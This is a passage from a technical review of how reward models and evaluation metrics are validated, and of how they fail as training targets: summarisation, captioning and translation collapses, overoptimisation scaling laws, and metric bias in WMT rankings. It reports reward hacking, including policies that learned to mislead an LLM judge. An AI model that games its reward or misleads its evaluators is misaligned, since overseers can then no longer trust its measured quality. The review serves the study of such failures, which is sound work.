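Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor because the correlations for two older personalised benchmarks were 0.14 or below. But ranking the six models at random would give a correlation of 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time, so this evidence is too weak to support that claim.

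Calculated from the table's last two columns, the correlation between the best-of-16 and PPO ranks is 0.94. Best-of-16 therefore predicted the PPO ranking far better than the benchmark did. The same judge graded both, so the ranks may agree more than they would under human ratings. Best-of-16 also did not identify the reward models that Malik and colleagues found poorly matched to their policy in PPO.

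The least accurate reward model in the table, internlm2-1_8b-reward, came second here, but it damaged two of the four policies in Shang and colleagues' experiments.

### Watching the highest scores during a trial run

The test that takes the most resources is a short training run, usually judged by whether average true quality rises along with average reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* argues that averages can hide where the two disagree on the highest-scoring answers, which affect training most.

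*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore compares whole distributions of scores. Every 300 training steps, the policy answers 2,000 instructions it has not trained on, and the reward model and a trusted reference both score the answers. The researchers put the two sets of scores on a common scale and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart the two distributions are.

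Developers rarely have a trusted reference that can score thousands of answers. A cheaper version of the test has people rate a random sample of answers at each checkpoint, plus extra answers from the top tenth by reward. If human ratings of the top tenth stop rising while its reward keeps rising, the average human rating may soon stop rising too. Nobody has checked how well this adaptation predicts the outcome of a full run.

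Other researchers have proposed judging reward models directly by overoptimisation. Gehrmann cites Kim and colleagues (2025) and Wen and colleagues among those who attribute the weak link between benchmark scores and the performance of trained policies to limitations of the reward models.

### How far to trust a test's own validation

A test's correlation with training results is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of reward models, not the number of pairs in the benchmark. Ma and colleagues report that their accuracies are precise to about 3 percentage points because each rests on roughly a thousand pairs, but their correlation is based on only six reward models.

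A standard way to approximate the 95% confidence interval around a correlation r from k reward models is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(k − 3), and convert both results back. For r = 0.80 and k = 9, z is 1.10 ± 0.80, so the interval for the correlation is 0.29 to 0.96.

| Test and use | Reward models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best-of-n (Malik and colleagues) | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
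| RewardBench 2, PPO (Malik and colleagues) | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Weakest categories, DPO (Frick and colleagues) | 9 | 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| Harm-aware accuracy, smaller Llama (Shang and colleagues) | 13 | 0.4 | −0.19 to 0.78 |
| Personalised accuracy, PPO (Ma and colleagues) | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because reward models that share a developer or training data aren't independent. The 90 pairs in the study by Wen and colleagues come from only ten reward models, so they also provide much less information than 90 independent pairs would.

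A quick check is to remove one reward model and recalculate the correlation. In the data from Frick and colleagues, average accuracy on checkable answers correlates at 0.60 with the Arena scores, but at only 0.33 without the strongest reward model. For *Personalized RewardBench*, removing InternLM2 1.8B raises the PPO correlation from 0.37 to 0.90. When one reward model can change the result this much, we can't tell from the study whether the test works.

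Trying many measures and reporting the best also biases the correlation upward. If 20 independent measures had no real connection with the results, the highest correlation across nine reward models would still exceed 0.6 more than half the time. Frick and colleagues compared dozens of combinations of measure and category, and found the 0.80 correlation by also varying the quantile. Many of those combinations overlap, which reduces the bias, but the correlation would probably be lower on a new set of reward models.

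The number of policies also matters. Most of these studies used a single policy. Shang and colleagues used four and found that the same test ranged from somewhat useful to slightly misleading.

Finally, the grader should be as unlike the reward model as possible. Wen and colleagues used true rewards and copies that shared a base model and training data. When they instead trained reward models on different portions of the data, accuracy became a much worse predictor. Shang and colleagues used a reward model as the grader, but found similar trends with a different reward model and with a GPT judge. Ma and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark pairs, but those pairs were designed to differ sharply, unlike the outputs of two trained policies.

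Frick and colleagues' check is the strongest of these because it uses human votes. But both the test data and the final votes came from Chatbot Arena, so the check may partly measure how well a reward model has learned those users' preferences. A hospital or a law firm would need to repeat it with its own users.

### A checklist

No single test is reliable enough to choose a reward model, so it makes sense to reject candidates using the tests that take little compute or labor, and save human ratings and training runs for the rest.

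1. **Sample from the policy.** Take several hundred of the prompts planned for training and have the policy write about eight answers to each. Include some answers from a stronger model, since a successful policy will eventually produce better answers than it does now.
2. **Measure ranking within each prompt.** Have people rank a few answers per prompt without seeing the scores, and make sure that many comparisons are between good and very good answers. Calculate Kendall's correlation for each prompt, harm-aware accuracy, and the quality of the answer picked by best-of-n. Programs can replace people where answers are checkable.
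3. **Count ties and check the spread.** Record how often different answers get the same score and how often a whole group does. Then check the opposite fault, with answers that people consider equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) calls this fault oversensitivity and measures it separately from the ability to tell good answers from bad. Grouping similar scores together widened the gap between correct and incorrect answers for three of the four reward models it tested. Scoring the same answer twice shows how much of an LLM judge's spread is noise.
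4. **Look at the worst category.** Report results separately for each kind of prompt, and compare each with other reward models' results on the same prompts. With 100 pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so a bad result in a small category calls for more labels before rejection. If the weakness is real, leave those prompts out of training or use another evaluator for them.
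5. **Run a short pilot.** Train the actual policy with the two or three best candidates, using the planned algorithm and settings. Repeat each run, because results can vary: on one dataset, the three runs with internlm2-1_8b-reward had a standard deviation larger than their average loss in quality. Have people compare outputs from several checkpoints with those of the untrained policy, and read the highest-scoring ones. A reward model that learns fastest in a short pilot may still do worse later, so continue these checks during the full run.

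## How validated metrics fail as training targets

Several research groups have trained a model on a trusted metric and found that the outputs got worse as the score rose. The best-documented cases come from summarisation, image captioning and translation, where researchers could check the outputs using human judgments or other metrics.

### Metrics that ignore fluency

ROUGE is the standard overlap metric for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with a human-written one, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used ROUGE-L as a reward without reporting how well it agreed with human ratings. For each news article, the model wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word. Training made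 the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher on ROUGE-L than the other summary, and less probable if it scored lower.

Five raters then scored each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written which:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the words of human summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
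| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone produced the highest score and the least readable summaries. They often ended in fragments, such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Fragments can still match words in the human summary, and ROUGE has no penalty for broken grammar. The summary with these fragments scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the original model's summary of the same article.

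The fix was to keep training the model to predict human summaries while also rewarding it for ROUGE-L. This gave up some of the gain in ROUGE but produced the best human ratings of the three models.

SPICE, a metric for image captions, had a much better record as a measure of quality than ROUGE, which was never very convincing. It converts a caption into a graph of objects, their attributes and the relations between them, then compares this with a graph built from human captions. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) reports that SPICE was the only metric at the time that correlated strongly with human ratings. It also ranked human captions above those of every competing system, whereas older metrics ranked the winning systems' captions above human ones.

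When Liu, Zhu and colleagues used SPICE as a reward, the captions became long and repetitive. One contained "a street with a bus on the street with a bus on". SPICE checks whether a caption mentions the right things but mostly ignores how it is written. The researchers therefore combined it, in equal weight, with CIDEr, an overlap metric that is sensitive to wording, and called the mixture SPIDEr.

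Raters judged captions for 492 images. They found 38% of the original model's captions at least acceptable, and significantly more of those from the model trained on SPIDEr. The SPIDEr model also beat one trained on a mixture of four older metrics by about 4 percentage points, although the model trained on the mixture scored higher on every standard metric. The raters did not see captions from the model trained on SPICE alone, so the evidence against that model consists of sample captions and low scores on other metrics.

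Liu, Zhu and colleagues concluded that a metric should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those captions. SPICE met the first requirement but not the second, which is the one that matters for training.

### High scores for unrelated text

The reference-based metric BLEURT had agreed with human ratings, and Freitag's raters had preferred the translations it chose in MBR decoding. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used it in minimum risk training, where the model produces 12 candidate translations of each sentence and training shifts probability towards those with higher scores.

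In English-to-German translation, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero and COMET became negative. The trained model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences with the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and helpful staff, and another 386 with a near-copy. The repeated text scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

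Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the translation model's training corpus, which explains why the model could easily produce such sentences. They suspect that BLEURT scores such sentences highly for a related reason, since its own training data came partly from translation corpora. Training on BLEURT also made English-to-Chinese translation collapse, but translation into English remained stable.

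BARTScore, which rates text by the probability a language model assigns to it, failed differently. A German–English model trained on it often repeated the word "Mallorca!" COMET and a similar metric, UniTE, caused no such collapse, although BLEU fell when either was the reward. But the researchers judged the results by other metrics and by reading samples, so they could have missed a fault that all the metrics share.

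Quality estimation (QE) metrics score translations without a reference translation. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used them as rewards because recent ones agreed so well with human ratings. The model sampled eight translations of each source sentence, then trained on the one that the QE metric scored highest. This process ran 10 or 20 times.

In one example, a correct translation of a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky scored 2.84. The same translation followed by invented advice on responsible drinking scored higher, at 5.60. So did a German translation, at 4.58, although the task was to translate into English. These faults were rare early in training but could become much more common later.

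Repeated selection can cause such a surge even if the fault is very rare at first. Suppose 1% of samples are in the wrong language, these always score highest, and each round keeps the highest-scoring of eight samples and trains the model to reproduce the kept data exactly. The chance that at least one of the eight is in the wrong language is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 8%, so the share of wrong-language samples rises to 8% after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three. Real training moves more slowly, but the growth has the same shape.

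The table gives average BLEURT scores on the test sets when an older COMET QE metric was the reward. The last column shows the scores with an added rule that rejected translations of implausible length or in the wrong language.

| Model and languages | Before | QE reward | QE reward with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, well-resourced | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, less data | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
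| NLLB-1.3B, well-resourced | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| NLLB-1.3B, less data | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

In the worst case, the reference-based COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT fell by 18 points. Many translations were in the wrong language, an error that neither COMET nor the related QE metric penalised enough. Peter and colleagues had found a similar weakness when filtering data, as had Tan and colleagues when choosing among samples.

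Professional translators compared the corrected Llama model with the model it was trained from. They judged its translations better or equally good in 92.5% of cases from English into Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese into English. Because these shares include ties, they are stronger evidence that training did no harm than that it helped. The comparison did not include the models trained without the rule.

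### LLM judges that outputs can mislead

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with LLM judges. A large model served as the trusted judge and labelled data for training smaller judges, some of which reasoned before giving a score while others scored directly. This training greatly narrowed the gap between the two kinds in agreement with the trusted judge, but they had very different effects when used as rewards.

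Policies trained with the direct judges followed the familiar pattern of rising rewards and falling scores from the trusted judge. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored very highly with the trusted judge, which would normally count as success, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to mislead it. The same outputs also misled a different model that judges a popular benchmark.

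In R-Align's comparison, one of two equally accurate judges caused a collapse, but it at least showed up as a drop in test results. Here, the measure meant to detect the problem rose along with the reward.

### Outside the range of the ratings

Human ratings cover only outputs that existing systems produced. No system in a translation contest responds to a news sentence with a hotel review, so the ratings contained no examples that could be used to train BLEURT to score such an output low or to check whether it did. If a faulty output appears once in 100,000 samples, a validation set of 2,000 outputs has only a 2% chance of containing it, and even then it would hardly change the metric's correlation with human ratings. But if the metric scores that output above all others, training on the metric can make it the model's usual output.

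A metric can work for reranking and then fail in training because training changes the model. Best-of-n can select only from what the original model produces in a few samples, but each training update makes the model more likely to produce outputs that were once too rare to matter.

Random errors in the metric alone cannot explain the damage. Wen and colleagues solved the case where quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. In that case, a fixed share of any rise in reward is a real gain in quality, so quality never falls. Quality falls only if the relation between reward and quality changes as the outputs change. For example, longer answers may be better within the range that people rated but worse beyond it.

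### Quality as a function of distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality rises and then falls with increasing optimisation against a reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and used the large model's scores as the measure of true quality.

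They expressed the amount of optimisation as the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. To calculate it, take each answer the optimised policy gives, divide its new probability by its old one, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. If every answer the policy now gives has become twice as probable, KL is ln 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n, they calculated KL from the number of samples:

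KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, the gain in true quality followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and must be fitted to data. The first term is the gain, which grows at a constant rate, and β determines how quickly the damage grows. β was smaller for larger reward models. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve from data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning does not hold very close to the starting policy.

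For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. At 16 samples, KL is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83 and d is 1.35, so the best-of-n gain is 1.35 × (1 − 0.2 × 1.35) = 0.99. The other values follow in the same way:

| KL | Samples needed | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1.8 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
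| 6.2 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 55 | – | – | 1.48 |
| 200 | – | – | 0.99 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), which here is about 1,400 samples. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which here is a KL of 55. As in the actual findings, reinforcement learning needs much more KL for the same gain but reaches a higher peak, so a KL limit that suits one method is wrong for the other.

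Larger policies gained less from the same reward model, but their quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that methods like DPO also overoptimize. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

More preference data moves the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, again used a large reward model in place of people, with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

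√(the smaller of KL and ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once KL exceeds about ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Ten times as many comparisons add only ln 10, or 2.3, to the useful KL. If the limit was 8, it becomes 10.3, and the achievable gain rises by 13%. The experiments used best-of-n and a related way of reweighting the policy's answers, so these limits do not carry over directly to PPO.

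All of these curves use a model to measure quality. If the policy learns to exploit that model's errors too, as it did in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, measured quality peaks later than real quality.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Most developers rely on a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model should be reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are rare but not vanishingly rare.

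Suppose the metric's errors give each output from the starting policy a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average reward at least 10 points higher. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15, much less than that of best-of-4 sampling. If the new policy instead produces outputs scoring above 100,000, a rate of 0.01% is enough for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.002. The average reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and true quality stays the same.

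The same strategy is impractical when scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores above 1,000 would then be so improbable that producing them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

The result proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 outputs of a chat model were approximately normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found some, but they were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

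Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall, probably because errors in real reward models depend on quality. For example, suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores an output exactly if its quality is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise adds a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet among outputs that score above 6, those with quality between −1 and 1 outnumber those with quality above 6 by more than a million to one.

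Clipping the reward at a maximum value removes heavy tails. It is a reasonable precaution for a learned score of text quality, but it would distort a reward whose extreme values are real, such as the profit of a trading program.

### Remedies compared

The remedies differ in how directly anyone has tested them:

| Remedy | Best result | How it was judged |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Similar to stopping early | Large reward model |
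| Adding word prediction to the reward | More readable summaries than before training | Human ratings |
| Mixing metrics | Better captions than before training | Human ratings |
| Rejecting known faults | No collapse in translation | BLEURT, with human ratings of one corrected model |
| Retraining the metric on its failures | Fewer wrong numbers | Error counts, in selection only |
| Refreshing the reward model | Higher predicted peak | Calculation |

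**KL limits and early stopping.** Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the reward at a given KL divergence but did not improve true quality. It only made quality level off sooner, as early stopping would. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings, but Liu, Yu and colleagues also saw no benefit from a KL penalty.

Early stopping needs a measure other than the reward. Yan and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest BLEURT score, which was the one that produced hotel reviews. COMET and UniTE both improved before the collapse, so checking an independent metric would have found a better model. In the worst translation case, however, BLEURT began to fall as soon as training started, so early stopping could only have kept the original model.

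**Mixing objectives or rewards** is the remedy with the most support from human evaluations, which cover both summaries and captions. Yan and colleagues also prevented the BLEURT collapse by giving word prediction 40% to 60% of the weight in training, or by combining BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. With either combination, all 3,003 test translations were again different from one another. They had no human ratings, but the collapse was obvious enough that its disappearance is convincing.

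Combining metrics helps only if they have different faults. Adding COMET to the related QE metric would probably not have stopped the wrong-language translations, since neither metric penalized them. Gehrmann suggests that rubrics could help in a similar way, by replacing one overall preference with several criteria. But if one judge scores every criterion, an output that misleads the judge can score too high on all of them.

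**Repairing the metric.** He and colleagues' rule took little compute and worked well for faults that a program can detect. It does not detect invented content of plausible length, and language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text. Adding examples of failures to the metric's training data could cover more kinds of fault. Amrhein and Sennrich's retrained COMET only partly fixed the problem when used to select translations, and they did not train a translation model on it. If a developer does, the next round of training will probably expose faults that the new data do not cover.

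**Refreshing the reward model.** Instead of predicting which failures will occur, a developer can pause training, have people compare the policy's current answers, and train a new reward model on the results. If a run is divided into k equal stages with a new reward model for each, the curve for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of

β × d × ln k

In the earlier example, two stages would raise the gain at a KL of 55 from 1.48 to 2.50. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in each stage and that the distances add up, and they did not test it. Training in stages is the only remedy here that extends the human ratings to the outputs the policy has moved to, but it needs new human labels at every stage.

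### Rewards that improved human ratings

Optimising a metric has also improved outputs as judged by people. The SPIDEr captions are the clearest case because raters compared models that differed only in their training. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), raters found summaries significantly more relevant when the model had been trained on new metrics. A learned combination of metrics worked better than an equally weighted one, and the researchers attribute this to the lower weight it gave ROUGE-L.

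Two other summarisation studies suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) trained a model with a mixed reward for matching the reference, covering its important content and following logically from it. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning to choose which sentences to rewrite, which gives the model less opportunity to learn broken grammar. Raters preferred both models to an earlier system for relevance and readability. But that system came from another research group and differed in more than its training, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reward.

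## Measuring the improvement after a metric has been used

Developers who have selected data, outputs or rewards with a metric usually want to know how much it helped. If they check with the same metric, its score exaggerates the improvement. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* calls this problem metric interference. A metric M normally scores a system's output h(x) for a source text x, often with a reference r:

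score = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, the output itself depends on the metric or on a related one, written M′:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Interference is direct when a metric picks among finished outputs, as in QE reranking or MBR decoding (which keeps the candidate most similar to the others). It is indirect when the metric has influenced the model's weights by filtering the training data or supplying a reward.

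Even a sound metric's scores overstate the improvement after the metric has been used directly. Suppose that quality and score are jointly normal among a model's translations of a sentence, with a correlation of 0.4. If the metric is used to pick the highest-scoring of 20 translations, the score rises by an average of 1.87 standard deviations, the expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws. Quality rises by an average of only 0.4 × 1.87 = 0.75 standard deviations, so treating the rise in score as a rise in quality overstates the gain by a factor of 2.5.

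### Scores after reranking and filtering

The researchers behind *Adding Chocolate to Mint* sampled 20 translations of each segment from Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation, and chose among them by MBR decoding with different metrics. These are the English–Chinese results, with the greedy translation as the baseline:

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET-XL | chrF |
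|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 43.45 |

Each metric gives its highest score to the translations selected with it. By a rule of thumb cited in the paper, a gain of more than 1 COMET point means that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But that rule assumes no interference from using the metric for selection, and here chrF fell by 3.5 points and BLEURT fell slightly. In the other three language pairs, selection by COMET or BLEURT raised scores on all the neural metrics, while scores on the overlap metrics still fell.

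Filtering had a milder effect. The same researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small general language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs chosen from 10 million at random or by one of three QE metrics. For MetricX, lower scores are better.

| Data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 76.78 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 79.28 | 26.57 |
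| xCOMET-QE | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 77.51 | 26.13 |
| MetricX-QE | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 78.74 | 24.04 |

Filtered data scored better than random data in 25 of 27 comparisons (three filters, each evaluated with nine metrics), but each of the three QE metrics used as filters scored its own selection highest. The evidence that a filter is the most useful is strongest for CometKiwi, because COMET, BLEURT and both overlap metrics also scored its selection highest, although COMET is closely related to CometKiwi.

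### Why a second metric may not help

The usual precaution is to evaluate with a metric that played no part in development. It works only if the two metrics make different errors. In the example above, add a metric B that also has a correlation of 0.4 with quality. When metric A picks the best of 20, B's score rises by 1.87 times the correlation between A and B:

| Errors of A and B | Correlation between A and B | Rise in quality | Rise in B's score |
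|---|---|---|---|
| Largely shared | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Unrelated | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Opposed | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.19 |

A quality gain of 0.75 should raise B's score by 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, and it does if the metrics' errors are unrelated. If the metrics share errors, almost three-quarters of the rise in B is spurious. In the last row, B falls even though the translations improved. Therefore, neither a fall in chrF nor a rise in BLEURT after neural reranking proves that translation quality moved in the same direction.

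Neural translation metrics share errors because their developers train similar models on much the same human ratings. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* traces the effect in individual translations by comparing two ways of improving on Tower-v2-7B. After a switch to the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, without using any metric to select outputs, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. After using COMET to select among the 7B model's samples, they moved in the same direction for about 63%, and for about a third of translations COMET improved but chrF did not. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in a similar way, though less strongly. The disagreement between average scores thus came from a minority of outputs, which a developer could find and read.

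### Human ratings of selected translations

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used human raters to test whether improvement can be measured fairly with a different metric from the one used to choose the translations. They sampled 128 translations of each segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with many metrics, alone and in combination. Raters then annotated errors under MQM for 400 segments in each of six language pairs. The same rater scored every translation of a given segment, so differences in strictness between raters did not affect the comparison.

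Selecting translations with a single metric generally did not improve on greedy translation, and four metrics each made the output significantly worse in one language pair. Checking the result with a second metric can be misleading. Raters considered MetricX-QE's choices worse than the greedy translations, and COMET and BLEURT also scored them lower, but six other neural metrics scored them higher. A developer's conclusion would therefore have depended on which second metric they used.

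Freitag's raters had preferred translations chosen by BLEURT two years earlier. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that translation models have since become so fluent that selection has little left to improve, while its harm to accuracy remains. The penalties for Chinese–English user reviews fit this explanation:

| Translation chosen by | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
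| MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| Ensemble of metrics | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

In one segment, a customer asks whether an order has been shipped, and the seller answers that it has not but can go out in the afternoon. In the translation chosen using MetricX, the seller says that the item is not in stock. This translation had a MetricX penalty of 0.26, compared with 0.66 for a greedy translation with no accuracy errors. CometKiwi and COMET both scored the wrong translation lower than the greedy one. MetricX does not use the source, so MBR decoding with it can favour a fluent mistake that many samples share.

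The ensemble in the table did best overall. It ranks the 128 candidates by each of several metrics, neural and overlap-based, and keeps the candidate with the best average rank. Raters scored the translations it selected significantly better than greedy translations overall, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues think it works because a bad translation that benefits from one metric's bias usually scores poorly on others. The results come from one translation model and one rater per translation, so they may not hold for other systems.

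An ensemble of metrics improves the output but makes it harder to evaluate, because every metric in the ensemble was used to choose the outputs. If a developer includes all the good metrics, none is left to measure the result independently.

### Metrics that favour systems like themselves

Some metrics favour certain systems even when nobody has optimised for those metrics. A reference-free metric scores an output using only the source text, which is the same input the system had. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that such a metric is equivalent to a generation model. Searching for the highest-scoring output gives the best possible system by that metric, and other systems score well to the extent that they resemble it.

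The translation that scores highest on the metric Prism-src is easy to find. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, so that model's own top translation gets the best score. The German word "Kater" can mean a tomcat or a hangover. A translation in which a man has a powerful cat scored higher (−0.4) than the correct human translation, in which he has a hangover (−1.6). Reranking a strong model's German-to-English candidates with COMET-QE gave a COMET-QE score of 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in the 2019 WMT contest. The optimised outputs often scored average or worse on reference-based metrics.

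Deutsch and colleagues used the outputs that each metric scored highest in place of human references. They scored other systems by similarity to these outputs and correlated the results with the metric's own scores. The average correlations were 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval, a summarisation metric.

These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. If the output a metric scores highest is a good translation, good systems will produce similar output, and the correlation will be high even if the metric is unbiased. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study did not find that the bias had harmed Prism-src's rankings of systems. The low scores for human references are better evidence. On German–English, Prism-src scored all but one of the contest systems above the human translation. COMET-QE had less of this problem, probably because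 its training data included ratings of human translations.

The argument depends on human text being better than the systems' output, which is no longer always true. In the study by Kovacs and colleagues, both greedy decoding and the best ensemble beat the references in every language pair. But the underlying limitation matters more as systems improve. If a system becomes better than the model inside the metric, its improvements make its output differ from the output the metric scores highest, and the metric may penalise them. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reference-free metrics for diagnosing how a system behaves, but not for measuring progress.

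### Systems tuned for the WMT rankings

WMT's translation contest has had two prominent cases of systems that scored much better on metrics than in human ratings. Its organisers publish an automatic ranking, AutoRank, before the human ratings are ready. In 2024 they averaged two metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, for this ranking. According to *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024), they chose metrics built on different pretrained models to reduce bias. A version of Tower that used COMET for MBR decoding ranked first in all 11 language pairs on AutoRank, but not in the human evaluation.

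COMET was not part of AutoRank, so this was a case where a second metric is supposed to help. Tower was a good system, though the automatic ranking overstated its quality. In the MQM ratings that Freitag and colleagues collected for three language pairs, Tower came third from English into German, second from English into Spanish, and fifth from Japanese into Chinese, counting human references as entries. Its average penalty in German was 1.65, close to the 1.58 of the two leaders.

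In 2025 the organisers added LLM judges to AutoRank, which then combined three trained metrics with two versions of GEMBA-ESA, a prompt for marking errors and giving a score. One version ran on GPT-4.1 and the other on Command A. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that this was only a partial remedy, because trained metrics agree closely with one another and developers may have optimised for LLM judges too. Some teams had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward.

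The result was much the same as the year before. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair but did considerably worse than the top systems with human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, winning in 14 language pairs. The automatic scores for English to Egyptian Arabic show where the evaluators parted:

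| Evaluator | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to zero is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| AutoRank (1 is best) | 1.0 | 5.6 |

All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both LLM judges ranked Gemini higher. The average of the five scores favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT because three of them came from related metrics. Metric interference is a plausible cause of the disagreement, since the Shy-hunyuan-MT team used preference optimisation, but the scores alone cannot establish it.

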